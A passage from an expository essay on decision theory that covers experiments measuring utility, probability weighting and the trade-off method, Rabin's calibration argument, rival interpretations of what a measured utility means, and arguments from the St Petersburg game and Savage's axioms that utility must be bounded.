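These are good results for a method that many economists had thought impossible, but the largest sums at stake were about 50 cents. Moscati reports that Luce and Raiffa called the experiment "the most elegant in the area" but doubted that its measurements would apply outside the laboratory. In *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, Davidson and Suppes (1956) offered seven music students classical records as prizes instead of money. The students made so many intransitive choices that, by Moscati's account,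 it was hard to find even an ordinal utility. Most of them probably found the records too similar.

### When chances don't count at face value

Seven of the Stanford students also bet on a die that could land on only four sides, so that each side had a chance of 1/4. Five of them gave consistent answers, and for four of these five the chance of a given side counted for less than 1/4 in their choices. The average for the five was about 0.21. Either those four didn't believe that the die was fair, or they believed it and still gave the chance less than its full weight.

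The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the second possibility into prospect theory, which describes how people choose without claiming that they ought to choose that way. For a bet that pays x with probability p and otherwise a smaller gain y, the theory gives the value

w(p)·U(x) + (1 − w(p))·U(y)

where w is a weighting function that can differ from person to person. For bets with two prizes, this is Buchak's formula with w in place of her risk function. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005), in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference*, take from earlier experiments the averages w(1/3) ≈ 1/3 and w(2/3) ≈ 0.51. A one-in-three chance counts in full, but a two-in-three chance counts for little more than a half.

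Suppose a man has these weights and values every pound equally. For him, a one-in-three chance of £900 is worth £300 for certain, and a two-in-three chance is worth 0.51 × £900 = £459. An experimenter who assumes expected utility, with 0 for nothing and 1 for £900, gives £300 a utility of 1/3 and £459 a utility of 2/3. The first figure is right, but the second implies that the £159 between £300 and £459 is worth as much to him as the first £300. Bets with a one-in-three chance of winning give a straight line for his utilities, while bets with a two-in-three chance give a sharply bent curve, though his utilities are the same in both cases. More questions of the same kind wouldn't correct the error, because the experimenter is mistaking the man's attitude to chances for an attitude to money.

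The Harvard scale is especially prone to error when people treat probabilities as higher or lower than they are, because it relies on long odds. If a man treated the hand he could beat one time in a hundred as though he could beat it one time in fifty, the prize that made him indifferent had a utility of about 49, but Mosteller and Nogee would have recorded 101.

The Stanford die removed any preference for one side of the bet, but it couldn't reveal a habit of giving extra weight to the worse result. Suppose a student always gives the better prize of an even-chance bet a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58. The student would still change sides for a cent, since both versions of the bet have the same better and worse prizes. The check described above would also succeed. But the amounts assigned utilities of −3 and −5 would actually have utilities of about −2.4 and −3.9.

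### The trade-off method

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities when Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, proposed a way to measure utility without knowing the weights.

1. Choose a probability p, two reference prizes R and r with R larger than r, and a starting prize x₀ larger than both.
2. Offer a bet that pays x₀ with probability p and otherwise R. Against it, offer a bet that pays some larger prize with probability p and otherwise only r. Adjust the larger prize until the person is indifferent, and call it x₁.
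3. Repeat the question with x₁ in place of x₀, keeping p, R and r as they were. Call the new answer x₂.

In each question, the person gives up R for r in one case and wants compensation in the other. The first indifference gives

w(p)·U(x₁) + (1 − w(p))·U(r) = w(p)·U(x₀) + (1 − w(p))·U(R)

which rearranges to

w(p)·[U(x₁) − U(x₀)] = (1 − w(p))·[U(R) − U(r)].

The second indifference gives, in the same way,

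w(p)·[U(x₂) − U(x₁)] = (1 − w(p))·[U(R) − U(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. As long as w(p) isn't zero, we can divide both by it, which leaves

U(x₂) − U(x₁) = U(x₁) − U(x₀).

The two steps in utility are equal whatever the weight is. We can continue with x₃, x₄ and so on to get a series of prizes equally spaced in utility. If w(p) = p, the person follows expected utility and the same result holds.

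The cancellation depends on the weight staying the same from one question to the next, so every x must be larger than R. Otherwise the better prize could become the worse one, and its weight could change. The method doesn't require knowing p, so an event such as rain tomorrow would work, provided the person's view of it doesn't change during the questions. The rescaling that caused trouble with the walker and her umbrella is harmless here, because the adjustable prizes all arrive in the same state, and multiplying every utility in that state by the same number leaves the steps equal.

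Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the trade-off method usually takes a few more questions than its rivals and uses somewhat more complicated bets. Errors can also accumulate, because each answer becomes part of the next question. In their tests, people were more cautious when betting on years of life than on money, but the method found utility curves of similar shape for both. The extra caution appears to have come mostly from how people treated the chances. A doctor who attributed all of it to the utility of years would overstate how quickly further years lose their value to a patient.

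### Risky choices and direct judgements

Abdellaoui and colleagues used the method to compare utilities from risky choices with utilities from people's direct judgements of how strongly they preferred one sum to another. Their subjects were 50 economics students at the École Normale Supérieure in Cachan, near Paris, three of whom they excluded for erratic answers. Each student received 150 francs, about $25, but the choices were hypothetical. The experimenters wanted to use large sums, because they thought utility hardly curves over small ones, and they couldn't afford to pay them.

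The first bet offered a one-in-three chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000. The second offered a one-in-three chance of a larger prize and otherwise 1,000. The larger prize that made students indifferent between the two bets averaged 8,048 francs. After five more questions, the sequence of prizes reached about 26,800 francs.

The second task involved no risk. A student saw two changes, such as going from 5,000 to 6,800 francs and going from 6,800 to 14,800, and said which mattered more to her. The experimenters adjusted the sums until each further change mattered as much to her as the first step of her ladder.

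| Utility | Average sum from risky choices (francs) | Average sum from direct judgements (francs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 1/3 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 1/2 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 2/3 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows agree by design, because the direct judgements started from the first step of the ladder. None of the other differences is statistically significant. The steps get longer as the sums rise, so each further franc generally adds less utility. The one exception is the second step in the risky-choice column, which is slightly shorter than the first. In that column, the step at the top of the ladder covers about 50% more francs than the one at the bottom.

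To check the ladder against a more familiar method, Abdellaoui and colleagues asked 34 of the students what certain sum was as good as a given bet. The answers fitted the ladder when the chance of the better prize was one in three, but not when it was two in three. On average, the students valued a two-in-three chance of the top prize, with 5,000 francs otherwise, at 13,329 francs. Under expected utility this sum has a utility of 2/3, but on the ladder a utility of 2/3 corresponds to about 18,000 francs. Correcting for probability weighting lowers the sum's utility to 0.51, which corresponds to about 14,500 francs on the ladder and no longer differs significantly from the students' average.

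The experimenters fitted each student's answers with a curve in which utility is money raised to some power. A power of 1 gives a straight line, and 0 stands for Bernoulli's logarithm. The median power was 0.77 for the ladder and 0.64 for the direct judgements. For the two-in-three bets, it was −0.33 before correction, which is more sharply curved than the logarithm, and 0.77 afterwards. So the direct judgements agreed with the measurement of risky choice only after it was corrected.

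I would not lean on this agreement too heavily.

A test on 34 or 47 people can miss a real difference, and each of the five freely chosen sums in the right-hand column is higher than the sum beside it. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that the students gave too much weight to the first step because they kept seeing it. The correction also used one average weighting function for everybody. Another method, in which the students adjusted the chances instead of the sums, gave results that partly conflicted with the ladder's before correction and conflicted more after it. Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute the conflict to a known bias in questions that ask people to match probabilities. They may be right, but Nora's utilities came from very similar questions.

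### A small bet and a large one

All these curves bend, and Matthew Rabin's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) shows how little they can bend over small sums if the outcomes are levels of total wealth. Take the person who, at every level of wealth, refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110. If she maximises expected utility, then for every level of wealth v

u(v + 110) − u(v) ≤ u(v) − u(v − 100).

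The $110 just above v adds no more utility than the $100 just below v. Suppose also that her utility curve flattens as wealth rises, as it must somewhere for her to refuse such a bet. Then the $100 just below v adds at most 100/110, or 10/11, as much utility as the $110 just below v. So each $110 adds at most 10/11 as much utility as the $110 just below it.

Let the last $110 she owns have a utility of 1. The next $110 she might gain adds at most 10/11, the one after that at most (10/11)², and so on. This series never adds up to more than 10, however much money she wins. Going down, the values rise by at least a tenth each time. Losing $990 costs her at least

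1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁸ ≈ 13.6.

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1000 or gaining any sum at all.

The conclusion is nearly as extreme if she refuses the small bet only at some levels of wealth, which is more realistic because a millionaire would hardly notice the bet. Suppose she refuses it only until she is $11,000 richer, and her curve flattens no further beyond that point. By the same arithmetic, she must still refuse to risk $1000 for an even chance of $5 million.

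Abdellaoui and colleagues say the gentle utility curves they found after correction support Rabin's view that most caution about risk comes from something other than the curvature of utility. They also hold that prospect theory can accommodate his result. However, replacing expected utility with another theory does not necessarily avoid the problem. Safra and Segal (2008) prove in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general theories that give up expected utility.

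### Wealth or changes in wealth

According to Schechter's *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2006), the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that Rabin's problem arises for expected utility of wealth but not for expected utility of income, which assigns utilities to gains and losses.

Suppose each dollar gained adds 1 to a woman's utility and each dollar lost subtracts 1.2. An even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 then changes her expected utility by 0.5 × 110 − 0.5 × 120 = −5, so she refuses it. She refuses it at every level of wealth, because she measures gains and losses from whatever she currently owns. Yet she accepts an even chance of losing $1000 or gaining anything above $1200. Rabin's argument doesn't apply to her, because it combines refusals at different levels of wealth into a single curve of utility over wealth, and she has no such curve.

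This way out leads her to choose differently between the same final amounts. Suppose someone gives her $100 and then offers her the small bet. She refuses, and ends up $100 richer. Now suppose she is given nothing first, and can have either $100 for certain or an even chance of $210 or nothing. Both prizes are gains, so the gamble is worth 105 to her and she takes it. In both cases she chose between being $100 richer and an even chance of being $210 richer or no richer. To defend both choices, she has to treat keeping $100 and gaining $100 as different outcomes, and Broome would ask whether that difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other.

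Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms allow prizes to be either levels of total wealth or changes in wealth. Rabin's result is therefore evidence against expected utility combined with the assumption that people care only about their total wealth, though many economists regard that assumption as part of the theory.

The early experimenters had already measured the utility of changes in money. Davidson and colleagues point out that "−5¢" in Mosteller and Nogee's equation names an event in the game, losing 5 cents, not an amount of money. Their own repeat sessions suggest that this reading is right. Three of the eight students made exactly the same choices the second time, although the money they owned had presumably changed by far more than the few cents at stake. If their utilities had depended on total wealth, the bends in their curves would have moved relative to the bets. So when the experimenters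 gave 18 cents a utility of about 5 for one student, they had measured how much he valued winning 18 cents, not how much he valued owning 18 cents more.

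## What a measured utility is a measure of

For one of the Stanford students, losing 4 cents had a utility of −1, winning 6 cents had 1, and winning 18 cents had about 5. So the increase in utility from winning 6 cents to winning 18 was about twice the increase from losing 4 to winning 6. This might only summarize which bets he took. It might mean that he wanted the first improvement twice as much as the second. Or it might be a hypothesis that we accept because it explains his bets well.

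### Three readings of the number

On the summary view, a utility only describes choices or preferences. Binmore defends this view in *Rational Decisions* (2009), and denies that a person ever chooses an option because its utility is higher. The view has the advantage of positing nothing beyond what an observer can check.

In *Choice-based cardinal utility*, Baccelli and Mongin (2016) divide the strict view held by ordinalists such as Pareto and John Hicks into three claims: utilities only represent preferences, preferences only rank options, and choices reveal only that ranking. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

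On the mental view, a utility measures something in the person's mind, such as the strength of a desire. The philosopher Donald Davidson, one of the Stanford experimenters, later argued in *Essays on Actions and Events* (1980) that a person's desires and beliefs cause her actions as well as justify them. Mongin explains in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun* (2011) that Davidson also thought actions reveal these causes imperfectly, because different combinations of desire and belief explain the same action equally well. Asking the person doesn't solve this problem, since an observer then needs further hypotheses about what her words mean.

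The mental view makes better sense of weakness of will. Suppose a dieter eats a slice of cake and regrets it. On the summary view, the cake had the higher utility for him when he took it. On the mental view, he may have wanted to lose weight more than he wanted the cake, and given in to a passing impulse. Meacham and Weisberg object in *Rejecting Representationalism* that if utility includes every impulse strong enough to cause an action, it is just what remains of preference once we take away belief. We then can't criticise the dieter for failing to do what he most wanted.

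On the explanatory view, utilities are theoretical quantities that we learn about through their role in a successful account of what someone does. David Lewis proposed in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) that we should ascribe to a person the beliefs and desires that give her good reasons for her behaviour. Patrick Maher developed a similar view in *Betting on Theories* (1993). In the passage Elliott quotes, Maher holds that an attribution of credences and utilities is correct if and only if it belongs to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of a person's preferences, and better sense than any rival. The argument for the explanatory view is that scientists accept many unobservable quantities on similar grounds, without reducing them to instrument readings.

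### Whether a summary can give advice

Suppose the walker asks whether she should take the umbrella. On the summary view, her utilities come from her preferences, and Savage's axioms require her to prefer taking it, prefer leaving it, or be indifferent. If she already prefers to leave it, the expected utility of 4.4 represents that preference and can't be her reason for it. If she has no view yet, her preferences are incomplete, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

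The philosopher Martin Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory* (2009), distinguishes two ways of defending the expected utility rule. The first, which is the usual one, derives utilities from preferences among acts, while the second derives preferences among acts from the probabilities and utilities of outcomes. The second can guide someone who is undecided, but it needs a source of utilities other than her preferences among the acts she is considering.

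A defender of the summary view can reply that people don't form all their preferences at once. Before Nora had any opinion about the ticket with three possible prizes, she could work out how good it was from her judgement about the sure £100. She may find the result useful, and it depends only on a preference she already had and axioms she accepts.

However, this advice only tells her how to be consistent. Someone who chose B and C from the Allais urn can become consistent by switching from C to D or from B to A. With the utilities we gave the three sums earlier, she should choose B and D. But if £1200 has a utility of 10.4 instead of 11, B has an expected utility of 1.976 compared with 2 for A, and D has 9.976 compared with 10 for C, so she should choose A and C. Her two choices don't show which set of utilities is hers. On the mental view, there may be an answer, because it depends on how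 much she wants the extra £200.

Meacham and Weisberg raise a related objection. If we define a person's utilities as the numbers a theorem assigns to her, then nobody can break the rule "maximise expected utility". Anyone who has utilities in this sense already follows the rule, and it doesn't apply to anyone who violates the axioms, because she has no utilities.

### What a theorem leaves open

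The mental view gives the walker's utilities something to measure, but we still need a reason to think that the numbers we derive from her choices measure it. Meacham and Weisberg argue that a representation theorem doesn't provide one, because it shows only that she can be described as maximising expected utility. They point out that a cash machine can be described as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic without being one.

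In another of their examples, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility. He then acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but keeps his old preferences. The theorem assigns him the same numbers as before, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

A theorem's uniqueness result doesn't help, because it covers only descriptions of one form. For credences, Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. The walker's credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in fine weather become 0.5 and about −0.33. One of these is negative, so they can't be probabilities, but they keep the same order. If these were her real degrees of belief, and she converted them back to 0.6 and 0.4 before averaging, she would make the same choices. We can give a similar rival description of Nora, in which she values her prizes at 0, 1 and 16 and averages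 the square roots of those values.

This argument shows that a good fit with someone's choices is not enough to establish what her desires are, but it doesn't show that desires have no strength. Meacham and Weisberg regard credence and utility as partly theoretical notions inherited from everyday psychology, and they think empirical research is needed to find out what credence and utility are.

They also use the argument against a common defence of the expected utility rule. Jones wants above all to drink the glass of old malt whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. He may be behaving exactly as a puritan who maximises expected utility would. If rationality required only that his preferences fit some utility function, he would have done nothing irrational. To criticise him, we have to appeal to what he wants, and his choices alone don't reveal that.

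### The best explanation of someone's choices

Maher can answer part of this. He holds that if exactly one description of a person as an expected utility maximiser fits her preferences, that description makes the best sense of them and is therefore correct. We can reject the rival description of Nora because it includes a step, taking square roots, that explains nothing more about her.

Jones is a harder case, because the puritan description makes perfect sense of what he does. But choices need not be our only evidence. Jones may also have talked about the whisky all week. Elliott says that Lewis and Maher also use a principle of charity, which connects a person's beliefs with her evidence, and that functionalists can include the causes of mental states as well as their effects. Meacham and Weisberg add that beliefs and desires are connected with emotions, which can interfere with action,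 as when people who know that cockroaches are harmless leave the room instead of brushing one off a desk. An interpretation that accounts for such things as well as choices has a better claim to describe what someone wants.

The explanatory view also requires expected utility theory to explain people's choices successfully, and the theory often predicts badly. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but won't make the same drive to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could make these choices fit the theory by including a special pleasure in cheap groceries in the outcomes, but Meacham and Weisberg think it better to say that biases and habits interfere with people's pursuit of what they want. They also argue that psychologists have more accurate theories, including later versions of prospect theory.

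Elliott replies that the explanatory view isn't tied to expected utility. Many rivals to expected utility have representation theorems too, often with weaker and more realistic axioms. This seems right, but it means a person's measured utilities depend on which theory we accept. For the French students, correcting for the weighting of chances turned a sharply bent curve into a gentle one. If prospect theory explains more of what people do, the gentler curve is the better estimate of the students' utilities.

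Philosophers also disagree about how far such a theory goes beyond common sense. By Mongin's account, Lewis thought that decision theory only puts everyday psychology into formal language. Davidson thought that it improves on everyday psychology but also cannot separate desire from belief by observation. Mongin goes further than both and argues that the new concepts in Savage's system overcome some of the limits of common sense. The walker is a hard case for him, since we could rescale her credences and utilities together without changing any of her choices.

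### Four credences out of sixteen

Even if we accept the numbers that Savage's theorem assigns, it assigns too few. Elliott objects that the theorem fixes credences only for sets of states. The walker's decision has two states and two acts, so there are four possible combinations. A proposition can be true or false in each combination, so there are 2⁴ = 16 propositions, including one that is always true and one that is always false. Savage's theorem gives her credences in only four of them: that it rains, that it doesn't rain, that it either rains or doesn't, and that it both rains and doesn't.

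"I get wet" is among the missing twelve, because it is true only if it rains and she leaves the umbrella at home. Describing the weather in more detail wouldn't help, because no set of states is equivalent to "I take the umbrella" as long as a state leaves open which act she performs. Elliott's own example is that he will eat dinner tomorrow. He is very confident of this, but it depends partly on his choices.

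This matters for the argument that rational people have credences that obey the laws of probability. The walker could have credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in fine weather, which add up to 1 as those laws require, and also have credences of 0.5 in getting wet and 0.7 in staying dry, which add up to more than 1. Savage's theorem would not reveal the second pair.

It also makes it harder to explain credence through choice. We need some other account of how confident the walker is that she will get wet, perhaps one that draws on her past habits. But such evidence seems relevant to her credence in rain too. If so, her preferences alone no longer determine even the four credences that the theorem supplies. Her utilities come from the same preferences, so they probably require further evidence as well.

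Levi and Spohn would deny that an agent has credences about her own acts while she is deciding, but Elliott thinks this would have strange results. He expects to choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and after choosing it he will be confident that he did. If Levi and Spohn were right, his credence would disappear when he made the choice and return afterwards, which the standard rule for revising credences doesn't allow.

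Jeffrey's theory includes all sixteen propositions, but Elliott points out that the preferences it starts from are already a kind of desire, so they are less useful for explaining desire in terms of behaviour.

### Value or caution

Suppose Pia and Rolf are both indifferent between £100 for certain and an even chance of £400 or nothing. Pia feels the first £100 matters to her as much as the next £300, and she values a gamble by averaging how much its prizes matter. Rolf feels every pound matters equally, so the next £300 matters to him three times as much as the first £100. But he is cautious and values a gamble by averaging the square roots of its prizes and squaring the result. For this gamble, the average is 0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √0 = 10, so he values it at £100, since 10² = 100.

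If Pia's feelings about money follow a square-root curve throughout, she and Rolf rank every lottery in the same order. Both satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and we would assign both of them utilities of 0, 10 and 20 for nothing, £100 and £400. The curve describes how much different amounts of money matter to Pia, but for Rolf it describes how he treats risk. Buchak's separate risk function can't distinguish them either, since both can have r(p) = p.

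Daniel Ellsberg warned about this confusion in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954). Earlier economists had used "utility" for the satisfaction a person gets from goods, with or without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility from choices between gambles, so we can't assume that the two scales will agree. Moscati and Zappia, in *Between Worlds*, credit Ellsberg with clarifying the peculiar sense von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the word. Quiggin reports that Savage gave a similar warning and called utility in riskless situations a "now almost obsolete notion".

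The mistake is tempting because of a simple piece of algebra. Suppose someone prefers an even chance of w or z to an even chance of y or x. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(y) + ½u(x)

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z).

Baccelli and Mongin, following Luce and Raiffa, argue that the algebra can't show that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. The axioms concern only preferences between lotteries, so the utility differences reflect attitudes to risk unless we add an axiom that connects them with strength of preference. In Rolf's case, the steps from nothing to £100 and from £100 to £400 are equal on the measured scale, although the second matters three times as much to him.

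This affects anyone who uses Harsanyi's theorem to add up people's utilities. Suppose a council can raise Rolf from nothing to £100, or raise someone in exactly his position from £100 to £400. If the council uses the measured utilities and weights them equally, the two gains count equally. If it aims to give people what matters most to them, it should choose the second.

We can compare some utility differences without using gambles or feelings. In *Ordinal Utility Differences*, Baccelli (2023) disputes the common view that utility differences have no meaning when utility is only a ranking. For example, the step from nothing to £400 includes the step from nothing to £100, so it is larger on any scale that ranks more money higher. But we can't tell from a ranking alone whether the step from nothing to £100 is larger than the step from £100 to £400, which is the comparison that distinguishes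 Pia from Rolf.

### Revealing strength of preference without risk

The economist R. G. D. Allen claimed in 1935 that people cannot express the strength of a preference through their choices, so the only evidence for it is introspection or what they say. Patrick Suppes, who worked on the Stanford experiment with Davidson, disagreed. In *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences* (1955), Suppes and Winet set out to give comparisons of utility differences as precise a basis as von Neumann and Morgenstern had given to choices under risk.

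They suggested observing how much a person will pay, or how long she will work, to exchange one thing for another. We could ask Pia and Rolf how long they would staple papers to go from nothing to £100, and how long to go from £100 to £400. Pia should work equally long for each, and Rolf should work longer for the second. No risk is involved, so his caution makes no difference. But the method assumes that having more money doesn't change how much they dislike an hour of stapling.

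Suppes and Winet's other method uses only exchanges. Suppose a woman owns a toaster and a floor waxer. She can exchange the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If the toaster has a utility of 2, the waffle iron 5, the waxer 3 and the blender 4, the first exchange raises her utility by 3 and the second by 1, so she should take the waffle iron.

Baccelli and Mongin think this is the most promising way to base a cardinal utility on choice, because its axioms are themselves about strength of preference. They consider the objection that people don't volunteer for exchanges that make them worse off, so an experimenter would have to force them. They reply that experimenters always give their subjects artificial instructions, and that we can often avoid forced exchanges. For example, if replacing the toaster with the waffle iron is a bigger gain than replacing the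 waxer with the blender, then the reverse of the first exchange is a bigger loss than the reverse of the second.

They also say that exchanges avoid the assumption needed for the methods that use money or work, but exchanges seem to need a similar one. The woman is really choosing between a waffle iron with a waxer, worth 5 + 3 = 8, and a toaster with a blender, worth 2 + 4 = 6. If she wants a blender mainly to mix batter for waffles, its value depends on what else she owns, and her choice no longer compares the two steps. The sums are the same as in the algebra for lotteries, except that she gets both things instead of an even chance of either.

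How often someone chooses one thing over another is a less reliable guide to how strongly they prefer it. Savage's counterexample is a boy who wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favouring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favouring the bicycle. But he always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one. If choice frequencies measured differences in utility, the two very small differences between the pony and each bicycle would have to add up to a large difference between the bicycles.

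Even exchanges do not fix a utility absolutely. Baccelli and Mongin note that we could represent the same choices with ratios instead of differences. If we replace each utility u with 2ᵘ, the toaster, waffle iron, waxer and blender have values of 4, 32, 8 and 16. The waffle iron is worth eight times as much as the toaster and the blender twice as much as the waxer, so the exchanges keep their order. The choices fix the utility up to a zero point and a unit only if we have already decided to compare exchanges by subtracting utilities.

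Baccelli and Mongin cautiously conclude that a utility can represent a person's preferences, measure how strong they are, and still be based on her choices. The evidence so far is limited. Luce and Suppes knew of no experiments with these methods in 1965, and the French students judged which changes mattered more without having to choose between them.

Utilities of this kind could provide the independent starting point that Peterson's second approach needs, but we would still have to justify averaging them. For Rolf, an even chance of £400 or nothing has an average value of £200 on the scale of what matters to him, so by the expected utility rule he should prefer it to £150 for certain. But he prefers the £150. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives him no reason to change his mind, because his preferences already satisfy their axioms.

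## Whether utility must be bounded

In a finite list of outcomes, such as Nora's three prizes or the Stanford students' bets of a few cents, one outcome is best and one is worst, so the utilities lie between two limits. But sums of money and years of life have no obvious upper limit. A utility function over an endless list of outcomes is bounded if all its values still lie between two fixed numbers. Changing the zero point or the unit changes those numbers, but not whether the function is bounded.

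### The St Petersburg game

A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, she wins 2ⁿ ducats. She has a 1/2 chance of 2 ducats, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on, so her expected winnings are

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite. Someone who ranked gambles by their average payout would give everything she owned for a ticket, although the chance of winning more than 32 ducats is only 1 in 32.

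Nicolaus Bernoulli described games of this kind in a letter of 1713, and Daniel Bernoulli used his logarithm to answer the puzzle in 1738. For a player with no other wealth, the expected logarithm of the winnings is

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = (½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) × ln 2 = 2 ln 2 = ln 4.

The ticket is therefore worth exactly as much to her as 4 ducats for certain.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger replied that taking logarithms works only because the prizes are too small. Suppose the game pays exp(2ⁿ) ducats instead. The first four prizes are about 7, 55, 2,981 and 8.9 million ducats, and their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so the expected logarithm is again 1 + 1 + 1 + …. The same construction works for any utility function without an upper limit, because for every n some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ. It fails if utility has a limit. With a limit of 100, for example, the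 utilities can double only as far as 64, and the game's expected utility is at most 6 + 100/64, or about 7.6. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded.

In *Menger 1934 revisited*, Peters (2011) finds two errors in Menger's reasoning. Menger's game pays a player with wealth W the sum W·exp(2ⁿ) − W if the first heads comes on toss n. Menger thought no normal person would risk a fortune on this game, but the smallest prize is more than six times the player's wealth, so she can pay her whole fortune for a ticket and still be sure of a profit. Menger also counted the utility she might gain but left out the price. Bernoulli subtracted the utility she loses by paying, and this loss grows without limit as the price approaches her entire wealth. On the usual version of the rule, which averages the logarithm of final wealth, she should refuse any price of 7.4 times her wealth or more, because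 heads on the first toss would leave her with nothing.

Menger was wrong that a player with logarithmic utility would pay any price for a ticket. But Peters accepts that her expected utility is infinite, which is awkward in itself. Suppose she owns 100 ducats and borrows to buy the ticket for 738. She has an even chance of ending up with less than 1 ducat, yet by the logarithmic rule she should prefer this to a billion ducats for certain. The objection to Menger also depends on the logarithm having no lower limit. If her utility is instead the square root of her wealth, it can't fall below 0, and a game that pays 4ⁿ ducats has infinite expected utility even if she spends everything she owns on a ticket, as Menger claimed.

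Peters would replace the average over possible results with the rate at which wealth grows if the player repeats the gamble indefinitely. This gives the same logarithmic formula. He concedes that nobody could expect to play Menger's game more than once. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) adds that a limit on the utility of money makes no practical difference, since nobody's wealth is infinite. That is fair, but there are stronger arguments for a bound that don't involve ticket prices or money.

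### Savage's seventh axiom

Savage did not assume that utility is bounded. It follows from his axioms, and modern statements of his theorem, such as the one in *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2015), include it in the conclusion. As *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains, his first six axioms are enough for acts with finitely many consequences. He added a seventh, P7, to cover acts with infinitely many:

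If, given event E, act f is at least as good as each consequence that act g yields in E, then f is at least as good as g, given E. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least".

P7 leads to a contradiction if utility has no upper limit, although it sounds harmless. It implies, for example, that if a week in Rome is at least as good as a week in any place a mystery tour might go, it is at least as good as the mystery tour.

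1. Let Eₙ be the event that the first heads comes on toss n. Act f yields a consequence of utility 2ⁿ in each Eₙ. Act g is the same, except that it yields 4 instead of 2 in E₁.
2. Act f is better than any single consequence, for example one with a utility of 1,000. To see this, cut f short, so that it yields only 2 if heads takes more than 1,000 tosses. The short version has finitely many consequences and an expected utility just above 1,000, so it is better than the single consequence. The full version of f is at least as good as the short one, by P7 and the sure-thing principle, because they differ only after toss 1,000, where everything f yields is better than 2. The same reasoning applies to g.
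3. Since f is better than every consequence of g, P7 implies that f is at least as good as g. Since g is better than every consequence of f, g is also at least as good as f. The agent must be indifferent between them.
4. But f and g differ only in E₁, which has a credence of 1/2, and g yields something better there. By the sure-thing principle, she must prefer g.

She can't do both, so utility must have an upper limit. A parallel argument shows that it must also have a lower limit.

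The proof requires the agent to rank f and g. *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles* (2023) traces the bound in Savage's theory to two features: every function from states to consequences counts as an act, and the states divide into infinitely many events that the agent takes seriously. The first feature is also why the walker had to rank nine acts when she could perform only two. Anyone who thought that requirement excessive can reject the proof at its first step.

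### Lotteries with infinitely many prizes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many prizes, so it doesn't exclude unbounded utility. A woman who values every extra pound as much as the last can satisfy all five axioms. But the theorem doesn't determine how she ranks the St Petersburg lottery, which has infinitely many possible prizes.

Suppose we extend the axioms to lotteries with infinitely many prizes, and add that improving some of the prizes never makes a lottery worse. Continuity then requires utility to be bounded. If it were unbounded, there could be a lottery L in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize has a utility of 2, 4, 8 and so on, depending on whether that takes one toss, two, three and so on. As in Savage's case, L is better than any single prize, so by Continuity some mixture of L and nothing must be worse than a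 prize with a utility of 100. But even a one-in-a-million chance of L is better than that prize, because the chance would still be worth 200 if we cut L short after 200 million tosses. The same argument works for any other chance of L, however small, if we allow enough tosses.

Dropping Continuity doesn't help if we extend Independence to infinite mixtures. Suppose a lottery L is better than any of its prizes, and we replace every prize with a fresh ticket for L. Each replacement is an improvement, so by the extended Independence the new lottery is better than L. But the new lottery gives the same chance of each final prize as L does, so L would be better than itself.

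Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with two independent St Petersburg gambles. Suppose a woman holds the first and considers the second exactly as good. The first gamble's result is sure to be finite, so once she learns it, she will give it up, along with 100 units of utility, for the second gamble. Even before she learns the result, she can foresee that in every case she will end up with a gamble 100 units worse than one she considered equal to her own.

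### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee argues that someone with unbounded utility will accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utility, outlines his argument. We can construct such a series with the coin.

| | Heads on toss 1 (1/2) | Toss 2 (1/4) | Toss 3 (1/8) | Toss 4 (1/16) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
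| Bet 1 | −1 | +6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | −7 | +22 | 0 | 1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | 0 | −23 | +62 | 1 |
| All bets, continued forever | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

Bet 4 loses 63 if the first heads comes on toss 4, which turns bet 3's gain of 62 into a net loss of 1. Each later bet likewise turns the previous bet's gain into a net loss of 1. Each bet has an expected utility of 1 by itself, so she accepts them all and loses 1 no matter when the first heads comes.

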